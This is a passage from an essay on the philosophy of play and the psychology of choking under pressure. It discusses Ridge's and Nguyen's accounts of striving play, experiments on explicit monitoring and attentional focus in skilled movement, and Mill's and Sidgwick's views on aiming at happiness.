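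Ridge also cites a 1985 study by Smith and Vollstedt of how ordinary people decide whether some behaviour is play. Intrinsic motivation made almost no difference to their judgments. They relied on pretence, signs of enjoyment and flexibility, and judged behaviour with any two of these to be play in 93 per cent of cases. But people may rely on smiles and pretence because they can see them, whereas they have to guess at motives, so the features people use to recognise play may not be what makes it play.

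Ridge's own definition is that someone is playing if she is engaged in an unscripted activity for the fun of it. An activity is scripted to the extent that habit, instinct or a binding rule settles each step, as on an assembly line. "For the fun of it" means that the activity is fun and the fun keeps her going. She doesn't have to set out to have fun or think about having it, so a child can play all afternoon without considering whether she is enjoying herself.

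Reimer and Ridge disagree less than they seem to. Reimer says he is describing one feature that play shares with other activities, not fully defining play. Play could be autotelic, as he thinks, and still need the fun and spontaneity that Ridge describes.

### An athlete, a child and a bored card player

According to Suits, people can play a game without doing it for its own sake, so a footballer who plays only for her wages and reputation is playing football but isn't at play. Ridge agrees, and Huizinga, who excluded material interest from play, thought professional sport had lost much of its playfulness. But the footballer's wages may explain only why she turned up. Once the match starts, she could lose herself in it, and Gadamer would then have good reason to say that she plays.

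Reimer suggests asking how a player would feel about losing. For someone who played only for prize money, a lost game is a failure, but someone who played for the game's sake can be disappointed and still think it was worth playing. This question doesn't help with a footballer on a salary, who gets paid either way. It would be better to ask whether she would take the wages and skip the match. Many professionals would probably hesitate, which suggests that their motives are mixed.

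The boy with the chairs is an easy case for Ridge, because nothing settles what the engine will do next and the boy is enjoying himself. He is a harder case for Suits, who classes make-believe as an "open game", one without a finishing point, like a table tennis rally that both players try to keep going. The difficulty is that the boy doesn't seem to be struggling against anything. The boy's game could stop being play if an older sister dictated every line. Ridge says children's games of House or Doctor can become so scripted that they are closer to amateur theatre.

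Suppose a niece plays whist because her uncle needs a fourth player. She follows the rules and tries to take tricks, but keeps looking at the clock. She is playing a game, but she isn't absorbed in it, and because she isn't having fun, she isn't at play in Ridge's sense. If she then stops trying to win and puts down whichever legal card is nearest, she has stopped playing whist, according to Suits. Ridge thinks she is still playing, because she undertook to play with the others and sat down with them. Similarly, a chess player's tournament defeat still counts if he wasn't trying. Ridge is right about how people use the word, but Suits's stricter view points to an important condition for absorption, since whist is unlikely to absorb the niece while she doesn't care who wins.

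### Wanting to win for a while

Nguyen (2019) distinguishes two motives for playing in *Games and the Art of Agency*. In achievement play, people want to win, either for its own sake or for what winning brings. In striving play, they try to win in order to have the struggle, so they can care about winning even though it isn't what they are after.

Nguyen and his wife once took up racquetball for their health and enjoyment. He tried as hard as he could to beat her. But if a professional had offered free lessons to him alone, he might sensibly have refused, because he would have started winning every match and spoiled the games for both of them. An achievement player would have taken the lessons. Nguyen's book *Games* distinguishes his goal, which was to win, from his purpose, which was exercise and a good time. The example also shows that striving play isn't always autotelic, since he wanted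 the struggle partly for his health.

A striving player first takes on a disposable goal. Nguyen describes friends opening a new board game and sorting its coloured tokens into piles. They read in the rule book that whoever collects the most green tokens will win. Five minutes earlier they had no interest in green tokens, but now they work hard to collect them. When the game is over, they sweep the tokens into a plastic bag and stop caring about them.

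During the game, players have to care about winning, and in Nguyen's view it has to feel to them as if they want to win for its own sake. He describes a friend's ten-year-old son who was beating his father at Monopoly. Whenever the father was about to go bankrupt, the boy gave him money so that he could keep beating him. The boy understood that he was playing for the pleasure of the contest, but because he let that purpose decide his moves, there was no longer much of a contest.

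Nguyen concludes that the player must put her larger purpose out of mind. If a chess player kept remembering that she wanted a long and desperate struggle, she would have a reason to avoid checkmating her opponent, and would have to worry about winning too soon as well as losing. Chess tutors and parents do choose some moves for the benefit of their pupils or children, but they give up the thrill of a real fight.

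He calls this arrangement layered agency. Someone playing *Super Mario Kart* acts from temporary goals and abilities that the game gives her, while her ordinary self stays in the background. From time to time she steps back and asks whether the game is fun, and she will drop the controller if a fire alarm goes off or a friend texts in distress. She still has her reasons for playing, though she is no longer aware of them. If someone interrupts a chess player to ask why she moved her bishop, she can say that she wants to win, and if they ask why she wants to win, she can say that she enjoys chess.

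Nguyen compares this with relaxing, which is hard to do while reminding yourself to relax. He contrasts it with love, because someone who loves another person only for the pleasure it brings him doesn't really love her, and forgetting his motive wouldn't change that. A player's motive is harmless, so players only have to keep it out of mind while they play.

But the Monopoly story shows only that players mustn't choose individual moves to serve their purpose in playing, not that they must forget that purpose. A chess player could remember that she wants a good struggle, see that playing to win is the way to get one, and deliver checkmate without regret. Nguyen answers that players don't want to keep having such thoughts and keep having to dismiss them. That is plausible for a tense game, but it is a psychological claim that he supports with examples rather than experiments. He doesn't claim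 that complete forgetting is common or that all good games need it.

### Stupid games

Some readers doubted that striving play was possible. Nguyen told the American Philosophical Association's blog, in its *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, that he first answered them with ten pages of technical argument, then replaced those pages with a paragraph about what he calls stupid games.

A stupid game is fun only if the players try to win, and the most fun part is failing. In Twister, players try to keep their balance in awkward positions, and the best moment comes when everyone collapses in a heap. If they fell over on purpose, it wouldn't be funny. In the children's game of Telephone, a whispered message goes round a circle and comes back garbled, which is funny only if everyone tried to pass it on correctly. People who play these games for the laughs must try to succeed, even though success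 isn't what they want. If people can do that, striving play is possible.

Nguyen argues that Twister players really want to stay upright, and aren't just pretending to, by looking at what guides their choices. A player puts her foot wherever it will keep her up, so she is acting on the goal the game gave her. When people only pretend to have a goal, something else guides their choices. A con man who pretends to love a millionaire will hurt her whenever that helps him get her money. Children who imagine that tree stumps are bears run towards more stumps, although anyone who really wanted to avoid the bears would leave the forest.

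The philosopher Elijah Millgram offers a harder objection. In his example, a car salesman takes a pill that makes him want moonroofs, so that he can sell them with enthusiasm. When he loses his job and can buy a car at a discount, he won't pay extra for a moonroof, because he remembers why he took the pill. Millgram concludes that the salesman never really wanted one, and that nobody can acquire a desire just because it would be useful to have. Nguyen answers that the salesman only needed to have the desire, whereas a player needs to act on hers. She gets the struggle only by trying to win, so her reason for taking on the goal is also a reason to pursue it.

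The argument from stupid games convincingly shows that people can try hard for something they don't much want, but it is poor evidence that they have to forget why they are playing. Twister players giggle from the start, and most of them surely know that the collapse is the best part even while they try to prevent it.

Nguyen also argues for striving play with a less comic example, the role-playing game *Sign*. Players take the parts of deaf children in Nicaragua who are inventing a sign language. Each has a private truth to convey in silence, such as a fear that her cat thinks she has abandoned it. Nguyen added a house rule that nobody reveals the truths afterwards. The players work hard to make themselves understood but never find out whether they succeeded, and his groups unanimously prefer to play this way.

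### Ridge's reply

In *Fun and (striving) games* (2021), a reply to Nguyen, Ridge admires Nguyen's theory and wants to add to it. He argues that striving play alone doesn't teach people to hold their goals lightly, though Nguyen hopes it will. A player can strive for the sake of the struggle and still become obsessed. His example is David Sudnow, who was so taken with the Atari game *Breakout* that he rehearsed it in his head while walking down the street and saw its rectangles in a ceiling trellis at a Japanese restaurant.

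Ridge also doubts that many people manage pure striving play in serious games. It is easy in Twister, which encourages a relaxed attitude. In chess it is hard not to start caring about the result, so most players end up with both motives.

Ridge argues that Nguyen leaves out playfulness. Ridge describes a "playful stance", in which a person is ready to try things for the fun of it. Fun typically comes when people feel safe and notice something new or odd, and it widens their attention. Chess players often become attached to one clever idea and spend far too long trying to make it work. Ridge recommends looking over the board more idly, as one might scan a *Where's Wally?* picture, until a move stands out. A player who does this can also enjoy the beauty of a possible move during the game. Nguyen tends to leave that enjoyment for afterwards, and Ridge objects that memory is usually less vivid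 than the experience itself.

Ridge's playful competitor keeps calm by telling herself that it is just a game, or that what matters is learning from her mistakes. Nguyen wants players to put exactly these sorts of thoughts out of mind, but the conflict is smaller than it looks, because the thought that chess is just a game doesn't give her a reason to play a worse move, as the boy's wish to prolong the Monopoly game does. It may even help her find a better move if she was too anxious to look properly, and she can have it while her opponent is thinking. In another paper, *Illusory attitudes and the playful stoic* (2021), Ridge concludes that competing in earnest and being playful are in psychological tension but don't contradict each other.

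### Stepping back and staying out of the way

Striving players need to be able to reflect on the game and to stop reflecting while they play. Nguyen had to think about what he and his wife wanted from racquetball to choose it, to see why lessons would be a bad idea, and to stop if it was making them miserable. But he couldn't think about this before every shot. Sudnow couldn't stop thinking about *Breakout* when he was away from it, while the boy at the Monopoly board couldn't stop thinking about his purpose during the game.

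Good play can therefore include a little self-monitoring. Nguyen treats it as a normal part of playing for a player to ask herself now and then whether she is having fun. This fits the foot-pedal experiment by Genc and colleagues, where reporting on flow didn't seem to reduce it. Checking would spoil a close match if the player did it so often, or so anxiously, that she had little attention left for the ball.

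Striving play also complicates the suspicion that reflective people undervalue absorption. In the middle of a close match, Nguyen wants the next point, and if asked then what mattered, he might well say winning. He can recognise that he wanted the struggle once he is off the court. But reflection can go wrong too. Someone who looks only at what the players were trying to get, a heap of green tokens, will wonder why they bothered. To judge the evening fairly, she has to ask what it was like to try to get them.

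### Playing with a wink

Some people seem to play while watching themselves the whole time. Two friends might spend an evening on a terrible quiz game from the 1980s, mocking the questions, their own answers and the idea of playing it at all. If play requires people to forget themselves, these friends aren't playing.

Knowing that it is a game does not spoil play. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson thought that play depends on a signal that means "this is play". When one dog nips another, for example, both must understand that the nip is not a real bite. *Games are not cooperative* (2017) connects this with the rules of games and argues that such a signal requires self-reference. But the signal refers to the exchange between the players, so a dog can send it without wondering how well it is playing, just as Huizinga's boy could protect his train game without inspecting himself.

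The quiz players are more self-conscious than that, and so are people who play *Fiasco*, a storytelling game about crimes that go wrong. Nguyen says these players stand back from their characters and may have them act foolishly to make a better story. They are plainly playing, even though they think like authors for much of the evening.

One could reply that these people are still absorbed, only in something else. The quiz players have given up on winning and are trying to make each other laugh, perhaps without watching themselves. This is probably true of many joking friends. But some people enjoy clowning because they are aware of how they look. We shouldn't assume that they too must have forgotten themselves at some deeper level, because then no example could count against the theory.

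Ironic play is therefore a counterexample to the claim that all play requires self-forgetting. It is much weaker evidence against Nguyen's claim about striving play, because the friends may have a wonderful evening but are unlikely to feel much suspense over who wins the quiz.

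## Choking and attention to one's own skill

Psychologists use "choking" to mean doing worse than one's skill would lead people to expect when the pressure to do well is high. A golfer who has holed thousands of short putts, for example, might miss one that would have won him a tournament. The friends with the terrible quiz game could watch themselves all evening without this risk because nobody cared how well they played.

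Psychologists have two main explanations for why a skilled golfer chokes on a putt. According to the explicit monitoring account, he attends to the steps of a movement that normally runs without attention. According to the distraction account, worries about missing fill his working memory, which holds the few things a person can keep in mind at once, and leave too little attention for the putt. Kleist suspected that self-consciousness spoils grace, but if distraction is the whole explanation, thinking about his wrists would harm the golfer's putt no more than an unrelated worry would.

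### How a skill stops needing attention

A beginner putts by following instructions. She thinks about her grip, then her stance, then how far to take the club back, and has little attention left for anything else. In 1967, Paul Fitts and Michael Posner gave the standard description of what happens next, which Sullivan, Uiga and colleagues (2022) summarise in *Conscious motor processing and the pressure-performance relationship*. At first the learner consciously controls her movements using rules she could state, but she needs the rules less as she refines the movement. Eventually she has procedural knowledge, which lets her make the stroke smoothly but which she may find hard to put into words.

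Researchers can check whether someone has reached this point by giving them a second task to do at the same time. Beilock, Carr and colleagues (2002) review such experiments in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*. In one from 1972, skilled pianists sight-read about as well as usual while repeating aloud the words they were hearing. In another, experienced ice hockey players took a puck through a slalom just as well when they also had to identify shapes on a screen, while novices got much worse. But novices need to look at the puck, so they may have struggled only because they couldn't watch the puck and the screen at once.

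Beilock and two colleagues avoided this problem by using spoken words. Experienced golfers putted as accurately while listening for a target word as in silence. In a surprise memory test, they also recognised as many of the words as when listening was their only task. Novices did worse at both putting and recognising the words. Experienced golfers evidently don't need to attend to each step of a putt, but these results don't show that doing so would hurt them.

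### Why attention might hurt, and why it might not

The psychologist Roy Baumeister proposed in 1984 that paying attention to one's own skill hurts performance. Under pressure, people become self-conscious and check how they are performing a movement to make sure they get it right, and the checking interferes with the movement.

Rich Masters described in 1992 how attention to one's own skill might cause choking. Practice joins many small movements into a single unit. An anxious golfer uses the rules he learned as a beginner to control his stroke, which splits the unit into its old parts. He then has to start each part separately, so he is slower and can go wrong at every join. Masters called this "reinvestment" because the golfer uses old knowledge again. Some people seem more prone to it than others, and Masters and his colleagues later developed a ten-item questionnaire to measure this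 tendency.

The distraction account comes from research on exams. An anxious student who keeps thinking about failing has less working memory left for the question. In a 2004 experiment, people under pressure did worse at arithmetic problems that required them to hold intermediate results in mind, but not at problems they had practised so often that they could remember the answer.

The two accounts make different predictions about who will fail and at what:

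| Task | If the person attends to the steps | If the person is worrying about something else |
|---|---|---|
| A beginner's putt | Little harm, perhaps some benefit | Harm |
| An expert's putt | Harm | Little harm |
| Mental arithmetic with many steps | Little harm | Harm |

Beilock and Thomas Carr tested the accounts against each other in 2001 by training 54 people to putt. According to Discover's *Why We Crack Under Pressure*, one group practised normally, another practised while listening to recorded words and repeating one of them, and another practised in front of a video camera. Only the camera group putted as well under pressure as before. This favours the explicit monitoring account, because if distraction caused choking, the group that practised with the words should have coped best. But the camera group may have just got used to being watched, whatever they were attending to.

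### Golfers and footballers

In the best-known experiments on the question, Beilock, Carr and colleagues (2002) told participants what to attend to and measured their performance, without putting them under pressure.

In the first experiment, 21 experienced golfers putted at a square of tape between 1.2 and 1.5 metres away on an indoor green. After 20 practice putts, each took 20 putts while listening to tones and saying "tone" whenever a particular one sounded. Each also took 20 putts while monitoring their swing and saying "stop" the moment the club finished its follow-through. Half the golfers did the tone task first.

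The balls stopped an average of 15.1 cm from the target in practice, 13.7 cm with the tones and 19.4 cm when the golfers monitored their swing. The small improvement with the tones could easily be due to chance, but the decline with monitoring was large and statistically clear. If the decline came from simply having a second task, the tones should have made the golfers less accurate too.

The instruction was odd, though, because the ball has gone by the time a golfer says "stop", and golfers don't normally care exactly when the club comes to rest. The golfers might have putted worse because they had to time a word to the end of a stroke. *From attentional control to attentional spillover* (Beilock and Gray, 2012) used a different task. Golfers heard a sound during the stroke and judged whether it came nearer the start or the end of that part of the swing. Experts again putted least accurately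 when they had to attend to the swing. This makes it less likely that the first result depended on saying "stop", although golfers don't normally divide their swings into segments either.

The second 2002 experiment was cleverer because it compared skilled and unskilled movements in the same people. Ten novices and ten experienced footballers, all right-footed, dribbled a ball through six cones using only one foot at a time. In one condition, they listened for the word "thorn" in a list and repeated it. In the other, they kept track of which side of the foot was touching the ball and reported it when a tone sounded. The table gives the average times in seconds.

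| Players and foot | Practice | Listening for a word | Attending to the foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, right | 10.26 | 9.70 | 8.81 |
| Novices, left | 11.02 | 10.47 | 9.30 |
| Experienced, right | 6.85 | 6.55 | 8.38 |
| Experienced, left | 7.93 | 8.21 | 7.01 |

Compared with listening for a word, attending to the foot slowed experienced players by almost two seconds when they used their good foot, but made them more than a second faster when they used their weaker one. Novices were faster with either foot when they attended to it. So the same instruction can help or harm the same player, depending on how well she has learned the movement. The results support Masters's idea that attention breaks up a movement that practice has put together, because attention slowed players only when they had already learned the movement well.

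But each group had only ten players, who each made two runs per condition with each foot. While attending to the foot, experienced players were also faster with the left foot, which they rarely used, than with the right. This is odd if attention merely returned the right foot to an earlier stage of learning. The pattern is convincing, but we shouldn't put much trust in the exact times.

### What batters notice under pressure

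Telling golfers to monitor their swing doesn't show that they monitor it on their own when they are nervous. The psychologist Rob Gray tried to find out in 2004 with a baseball simulator, in an experiment that Sullivan and colleagues call seminal. Batters heard a tone after the ball was released. In one condition they had to say whether the tone was high or low, and in the other whether the bat was moving up or down when the tone sounded.

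Batters under pressure made more errors and their swings varied more. They also became better at judging which way the bat was moving, but not at judging the tone. Worry alone would not easily explain why they knew more about their own bats. Gray told ASU News in *To hit or not be hit, that is the question* that experts who try to attend consciously to such actions "interfere with the automatic processes", which he considers one of the main causes of choking.

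This is better evidence about choking than the putting experiment, because Gray measured what the batters were attending to instead of telling them what to attend to. Still, it doesn't prove that they missed because they attended to the bat. Tense muscles could have made their swings erratic, and an erratic swing might have been easier to notice.

### Describing a putt afterwards

In all these experiments, people attended to a movement while they were making it. Flegal and Anderson (2008), in *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, tested whether thinking about a movement afterwards could also harm performance. Eighty golfers, half of them more skilled and half less skilled, practised an unusual putt until they could hit the target three times in a row. Half of each group then spent five minutes writing down every detail they could remember about making the putt, while the others rated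 how pleasant various words were. Everyone then tried again to hit the target three times in a row.

Among the more skilled golfers, those who had described the putt needed twice as many attempts as those who had rated words. They did no better than the less skilled golfers. Describing the putt had no measurable effect on the less skilled golfers, though it may have helped them slightly.

Flegal and Anderson had predicted this from research on "verbal overshadowing", in which people who describe a face from memory become worse at recognising it. They suggest several ways that describing a skill might harm it. Recalling facts in words might temporarily suppress the brain system for procedural knowledge. Describing the putt might split it into parts, as Masters thought. Or the golfers might keep paying attention to whatever they had just described, in which case the harm would occur during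 the next putt.

This experiment bears more directly on the worry about reflection than the other experiments do, because the golfers reflected when they weren't playing. But they reflected on how they had moved, not on whether the putting was fun or worthwhile. The violinist who decides on the bus that she has had a lovely evening isn't describing her bowing. If she wrote a detailed account in her diary of how she had moved her bow arm and then picked up the violin, Flegal and Anderson would have reason to expect her to play badly for a few minutes.

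They also suggest that teachers who constantly explain a skill may lose some of it, an idea they connect with the old joke that those who can't do, teach. They didn't test any teachers, and a study of wine drinkers that they cite gives reason to doubt the idea. In that study, describing a wine made people of intermediate skill worse at recognising it, but not experts. The proposed explanation was that describing an experience does harm only when people can perceive much more than they can say. The more skilled golfers were also only of intermediate ability, so a professional coach who has spent twenty years finding words for a golf swing may, like the wine experts, be unharmed by describing it.

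### Being watched and having something to lose

DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011), in *Choking Under Pressure*, think each account is right about a different kind of pressure. Being watched makes people attend to what they are doing, while having something to lose makes them worry about the result. Researchers had usually combined the two, for instance by offering participants money and also filming them.

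DeCaro and colleagues needed two tasks that were alike except that only one depended on working memory. They had students learn by trial and error whether coloured squares containing symbols belonged to category A or B. In one version, the rule was easy to state because a single feature, such as whether the symbol was red or green, determined the category. In the other, three features counted, and a square belonged to the category that at least two of them favoured. Few people work out this second rule in words, but they can get a feel for it.

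An experiment with 103 students first confirmed that different demands interfered with the two tasks. Having to watch for the letter S between squares slowed learning of the simple rule but not of the complicated one. Only learning of the complicated rule slowed when students had to think about each choice and rate their confidence in it.

Next, 130 students learned the categories under ordinary conditions and then either carried on as before or faced one of the two kinds of pressure. To create pressure about the result, the experimenter offered ten dollars for a 20 per cent improvement and said that a fictitious partner had already improved, so the partner's money depended on the student too. To create the pressure of being watched, the experimenter stood behind a video camera about a metre away and said that students and professors would see the film. The two pressured groups reported about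 the same amount of pressure.

The money slowed learning of only the simple rule, while the camera slowed learning of only the complicated one. Students in front of the camera relied more on explicit rules of thumb when learning the complicated categories, and those who did so more took longer to learn them. This suggests they were trying to reason their way through something that people do better by feel.

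In another experiment, with 37 students, a second task offset much of the harm from pressure when it drew attention in the opposite direction. Students in front of the camera learned the complicated categories at their normal speed if they also had to watch for the letter S. Students playing for money were no longer significantly slower to learn the simple rule if they had to think about each choice.

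Because sorting squares is very different from putting, DeCaro and colleagues tested a movement in their last experiment. Sixty-five students pressed keys to follow a square around a screen, without knowing that it often repeated a sequence of twelve positions. After more than 1,500 trials, students under no special pressure responded about 10 per cent faster to the sequence than to random positions. The advantage was the same for students playing for money, but only about 5 per cent for students being filmed. The overall difference among the three groups narrowly missed statistical significance, so this result is weaker than the others. The students had also practised for only one session, far less than a professional golfer.

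If DeCaro and colleagues are right, we can't expect a single explanation of choking. A footballer taking a penalty in front of 60,000 people faces both kinds of pressure. He might worry about the headlines and also start thinking about his foot, and each might hurt a different part of the task. The theory would also predict trouble for Kleist's young man, whose friend watched and laughed as he tried to repeat a movement he had first made without thinking.

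### Does self-monitoring explain choking?

Sullivan and colleagues looked at 29 studies, with 904 participants in all, that put people under pressure and measured both their performance and how consciously they controlled their movements. The tasks ranged from golf and darts to walking and balancing. Pressure increased conscious control in 64 per cent of the comparisons. The evidence was strongest outside sport. For example, people standing on a raised platform started to think about how they were standing.

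Performance got worse in only 53 per cent of comparisons and improved in 6 per cent. On the explicit monitoring account, experts should suffer more than novices, but in sport performance got worse in 43 per cent of comparisons for experts and 55 per cent for novices. But experts are more used to performing under pressure, which could hide any special weakness.

The review found little evidence that increased conscious control causes the decline. Only six studies had checked whether people whose conscious control increased also performed worse, and 42 per cent of their results supported the link. Two studies tested statistically whether conscious control explained the effect of pressure, and neither found that it did. In one, on tennis serves, distraction explained the decline, and in the other, on putting, heart rate and effort explained the effect of pressure.

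Counting results for and against is a crude method. The average study had 30 participants, too few to detect a modest effect reliably, so many of the studies that found no effect may have missed a real one. Sullivan and colleagues also left out experiments in which researchers directed people's attention, as Beilock and colleagues did. The review therefore casts doubt on the claim that people usually choke because they attend to a practised movement, but not on the finding that such attention can harm the movement.

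Ironic processes theory offers another possible explanation of choking, besides worry and self-monitoring. It predicts that someone under pressure may do the very thing he is trying to avoid. *Ironic and Reinvestment Effects in Baseball Pitching* (2017) contrasts this with reinvestment. A pitcher who reinvests should start to throw like a novice, while one who makes an ironic error should still throw like an expert, but to the wrong place.

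Attempts to prevent choking don't yet provide much evidence about its cause. If reinvestment is to blame, measures against it should mainly help people who are prone to it. Grove, Voigt and Raab (2024), in *Approaches to Manage Performance Breakdowns Due to Reinvestment in Sports Tasks*, reviewed 17 interventions with 996 participants. Thirteen stabilised or improved performance, but only four showed benefits specific to reinvestment. Some of those four gave athletes a second task to occupy their attention, but others had athletes attend to their own movements or put their performance into words, which should have made performance worse if reinvestment causes choking. Grove and colleagues add that most of the studies lacked some condition that reinvestment needs, such as real pressure or a skill that people had learned well enough to disrupt.

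### Telling people where to look

Researchers have separately studied what coaches should tell people to attend to, usually without putting those people under pressure. This work began in 1998, when Gabriele Wulf and colleagues had people practise on a ski simulator. Those told to focus on the wheels of the machine learned better than those told to focus on their feet. Wulf uses "internal focus" to mean attention to one's own body and "external focus" to mean attention to the effect of the movement. A golfer has an internal focus if she thinks about her arms and an external one if she thinks about the club.

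Many coaches adopted the idea. In *An external focus of attention is a condition sine qua non*, Wulf (2016) argued that studies of many different tasks had consistently favoured an external focus, and that there was no convincing evidence that performers' preferences or habits mattered. Chua, Jimenez-Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning*, combined the published experiments and found a small benefit for immediate performance and a moderate one for learning. They concluded that no amount of selective publication could explain these benefits.

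McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus* and reached the opposite conclusion. Selective publication tends to make published effects larger in small experiments than in large ones, because if journals mostly print positive results, a small experiment gets into print only when it happens to find a large effect. McKay and colleagues fitted 36 statistical models to the data, with different assumptions about whether there was a real effect and how researchers and journals had selected the results, then averaged the models, giving more weight to those that fitted better.

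The table shows how the estimated benefit of an external focus changed. Each number is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Measure | Chua and colleagues | McKay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate performance | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Learning, tested later on the same task | 0.58 (all learning tests) | 0.15 |
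| Learning, tested on a changed task | 0.58 (all learning tests) | 0.09 |

The case against an average benefit from an external focus is fairly strong for immediate performance but much weaker for learning. The estimate for learning is 0.15, with a range of −0.17 to 0.74, so a large benefit is still possible. McKay and colleagues also found that the effect varied a lot between experiments. An internal focus may be better in almost as many situations as an external one, but nobody knows which situations those are.

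Part of the variation may come from participants who didn't follow instructions, such as a golfer who is told to think about her arms but thinks about the hole. *Manipulation checks in focus of attention research* (2025) examined 78 experimental protocols and found that 53 per cent included no check of where participants directed their attention.

The work of McKay and colleagues does not refute the idea that self-attention harms skill, because it compared an internal with an external focus, while the 2002 experiments compared attention to a step of the skill with attention to something irrelevant. Attention to a step can also be an external focus. Beilock and colleagues' golfers putted worse when they monitored the club head, which is an external focus by Wulf's definition. So an external focus can be harmful if it is on the mechanics of the swing.

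In *Effects of focus of attention on baseball batting performance* (2007), players attended to their hands, the bat, irrelevant tones or the ball leaving the bat. Highly skilled players batted best when they attended to the ball leaving the bat. This worked better than listening to tones, so they did not need to take their minds off the game to do well. But this is a single experiment in a field where positive results get published more easily, and McKay and colleagues found no average benefit from directing attention further away from the body.

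The same caution applies to the experiments on choking. McKay and colleagues did not examine those, but samples of 21 golfers and ten footballers are also small, and a journal might have been less likely to publish the dribbling experiment if attention had made no difference. The effects in the 2002 experiments were large, and other researchers have found similar ones in field hockey and baseball, so they are unlikely to be wholly spurious, though they may well be smaller than they look.

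### Dreyfus, McDowell and Montero

Philosophers have argued about the same cases, partly because they disagree about what an expert's mind contributes when the expert is performing well. Dreyfus called the mindless skill of experts at their best "absorbed coping". His favourite example of its loss was Chuck Knoblauch, a second baseman for the New York Yankees who became unable to make the easy throw to first base. Knoblauch could still make difficult throws that left him no time to think. Dreyfus concluded that stepping back from the activity to reflect on it had destroyed Knoblauch's skill.

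McDowell replied that the story shows only how thought can go wrong. Knoblauch's thinking had become disconnected from his playing, but that doesn't show that he had played well without thinking. According to McDowell, a woman who catches a frisbee without reflecting still knows that she is catching a frisbee, and could say so. She needn't think about what to do with her fingers. On this view, the experiments on choking don't count against the idea that skilled action is thoughtful, because they direct attention to the fingers.

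McDowell's point is convincing but modest. Someone can know what she is doing in his sense without any thoughts passing through her mind, so he and Dreyfus could largely agree about what it is like to catch the frisbee. Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, makes a bolder claim in *Thought in Action* (2016). She holds that experts often think about what they are doing as they do it, including their own movements, and that this generally doesn't harm their performance. A dancer may attend to the line of her arm because that is what she is trying to get right. Montero objects that the experiments have experts attend to things they normally never would, such as which side of the foot last touched the ball. The strangeness of the task could disrupt them, so the results don't show that their usual thoughts do.

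This is a good objection to the tasks in the 2002 experiments. It is weaker against Gray, whose batters seem to have paid more attention to their bats under pressure without any new instruction. It also doesn't explain why the strange task helped the footballers when they used the left foot, since attending to the side of the foot is no more normal with that foot.

Experts report plenty of thinking. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, more and less skilled golfers said their thoughts aloud. Both groups reported more thoughts on longer putts and under greater stress from a new position. The groups did not differ significantly in how many of their thoughts were about the mechanics of movement. Dreyfus would have expected the more skilled golfers to no longer have such thoughts.

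But a golfer can think about a putt without thinking during the stroke. Beilock and colleagues found that experienced golfers take about ten seconds over a putt, from first looking at it to finishing the swing, and the swing is only a small part of that. Most of the golfers' thoughts could have been about the slope and speed of the green. If so, the think-aloud study supports Montero on whether experts plan, but provides little evidence about whether they think about their arms while moving them.

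Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain, in *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking*, also reject the common view that the experiments show that attention harms practised skills, and they want a broader account of how skilled performance breaks down. In related work they propose that control is shared between levels. Deliberate thought sets the aim and adjusts it as the situation changes, while more automatic processes carry out most of the details. A violinist can decide in the middle of a phrase to let it grow more slowly, and her bow arm adjusts without her planning each movement. If a string starts to slip, she may have to think about her fingers for a bar or two.

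Shared control fits the evidence better than either the view that experts don't think or the view that thinking never hurts them. It explains why a golfer can plan and a batter can attend to where the ball is going, while the footballers did worse when they had to keep track of their good foot. It also explains how the slow chess players could describe flow, since chess requires thought about the moves but not about how to pick up a piece. But it can accommodate almost any result, because the line between deliberate and automatic control can move with the task and the player. To make a risky prediction, its defenders would have to say in advance which details a given expert leaves to automatic control.

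Experts may also want to disrupt their own skills now and then. Toner and Moran (2016), in *On the importance of critical thinking*, argue against Wulf that elite athletes have to alternate between an internal and an external focus to keep improving. A golfer who finds a fault in her grip has to attend to her hands to correct it, and she will probably putt badly for a week.

### Which attention does harm

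The strongest evidence suggests that attending to the steps of a well-practised movement while making it harms performance. Weaker evidence, still worth taking seriously, suggests that describing such a movement in detail shortly before repeating it does too. Attending to the steps seems to help people who haven't yet learned the movement, and experts have to do it when they want to change something. There is little reason to think that experts are hurt by planning, by attending to the result, or by ordinary bodily feeling, such as a dancer's sense of where her weight is.

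This is much narrower than a general case against self-monitoring, which also includes attention to one's performance and feelings. A cellist who wonders whether the audience likes her, or whether she is happy, is not thinking about the mechanics of her bow arm. Those thoughts could distract her from difficult music, as any unrelated thought could, but the experiments on putting and dribbling give no reason to think they would disrupt the movement itself.

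Performing worse also doesn't necessarily mean having a worse experience. Beilock and colleagues' golfers finished about four centimetres further from the target than in practice when they monitored their swing, but they might have found the task absorbing, or funny. The tones didn't harm their putting but may have bored them. A novice footballer who gets through the cones faster by thinking about her foot may enjoy the run less than one who just chases the ball. The researchers measured distance and time, so we can't tell from their results who had the better experience.

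## Monitoring and pursuing one's own enjoyment

To find out whether people spoil an experience by checking how much they enjoy it, researchers have to measure their enjoyment, and they have done this with music, films, walks and parties. The idea is much older than these studies, though philosophers have mostly warned against aiming at happiness rather than against monitoring it.

### Mill, Sidgwick and Elster

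When John Stuart Mill was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about at once. He realised he wouldn't, and was depressed for months. In his *Autobiography* (1873), he says he came out of it with a new theory that people are happy only if they have their minds on something other than their own happiness, such as the good of others or an art they pursue for its own sake, and that they find happiness along the way.

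That claim is about aiming at happiness, and Mill then adds one about monitoring it: "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." He doesn't separate the two claims, but either could be true without the other. A woman might book a walking holiday purely because she expects to enjoy it, then spend the week thinking about paths and birds. A widower might notice that he is enjoying the lunch after a funeral, though he didn't go there to enjoy himself. Mill still believed that happiness is the purpose of life, and he recommended his theory only to people with a moderate capacity for enjoyment, which he took to be most people.

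Henry Sidgwick gave the problem its usual name in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). His "fundamental paradox of Hedonism" is that the impulse towards pleasure defeats its own aim if it is too dominant. He thought this applied to active enjoyments, such as sport or study, which people can't experience fully while pleasure is their main conscious aim, but hardly to passive bodily pleasures, such as a warm bath. Sidgwick's paradox, too, is therefore about aiming at pleasure. He didn't find it very troubling in practice, because people constantly lose sight of why they took something up and start to care about the thing itself, as Nguyen's striving player does when she tries to win.

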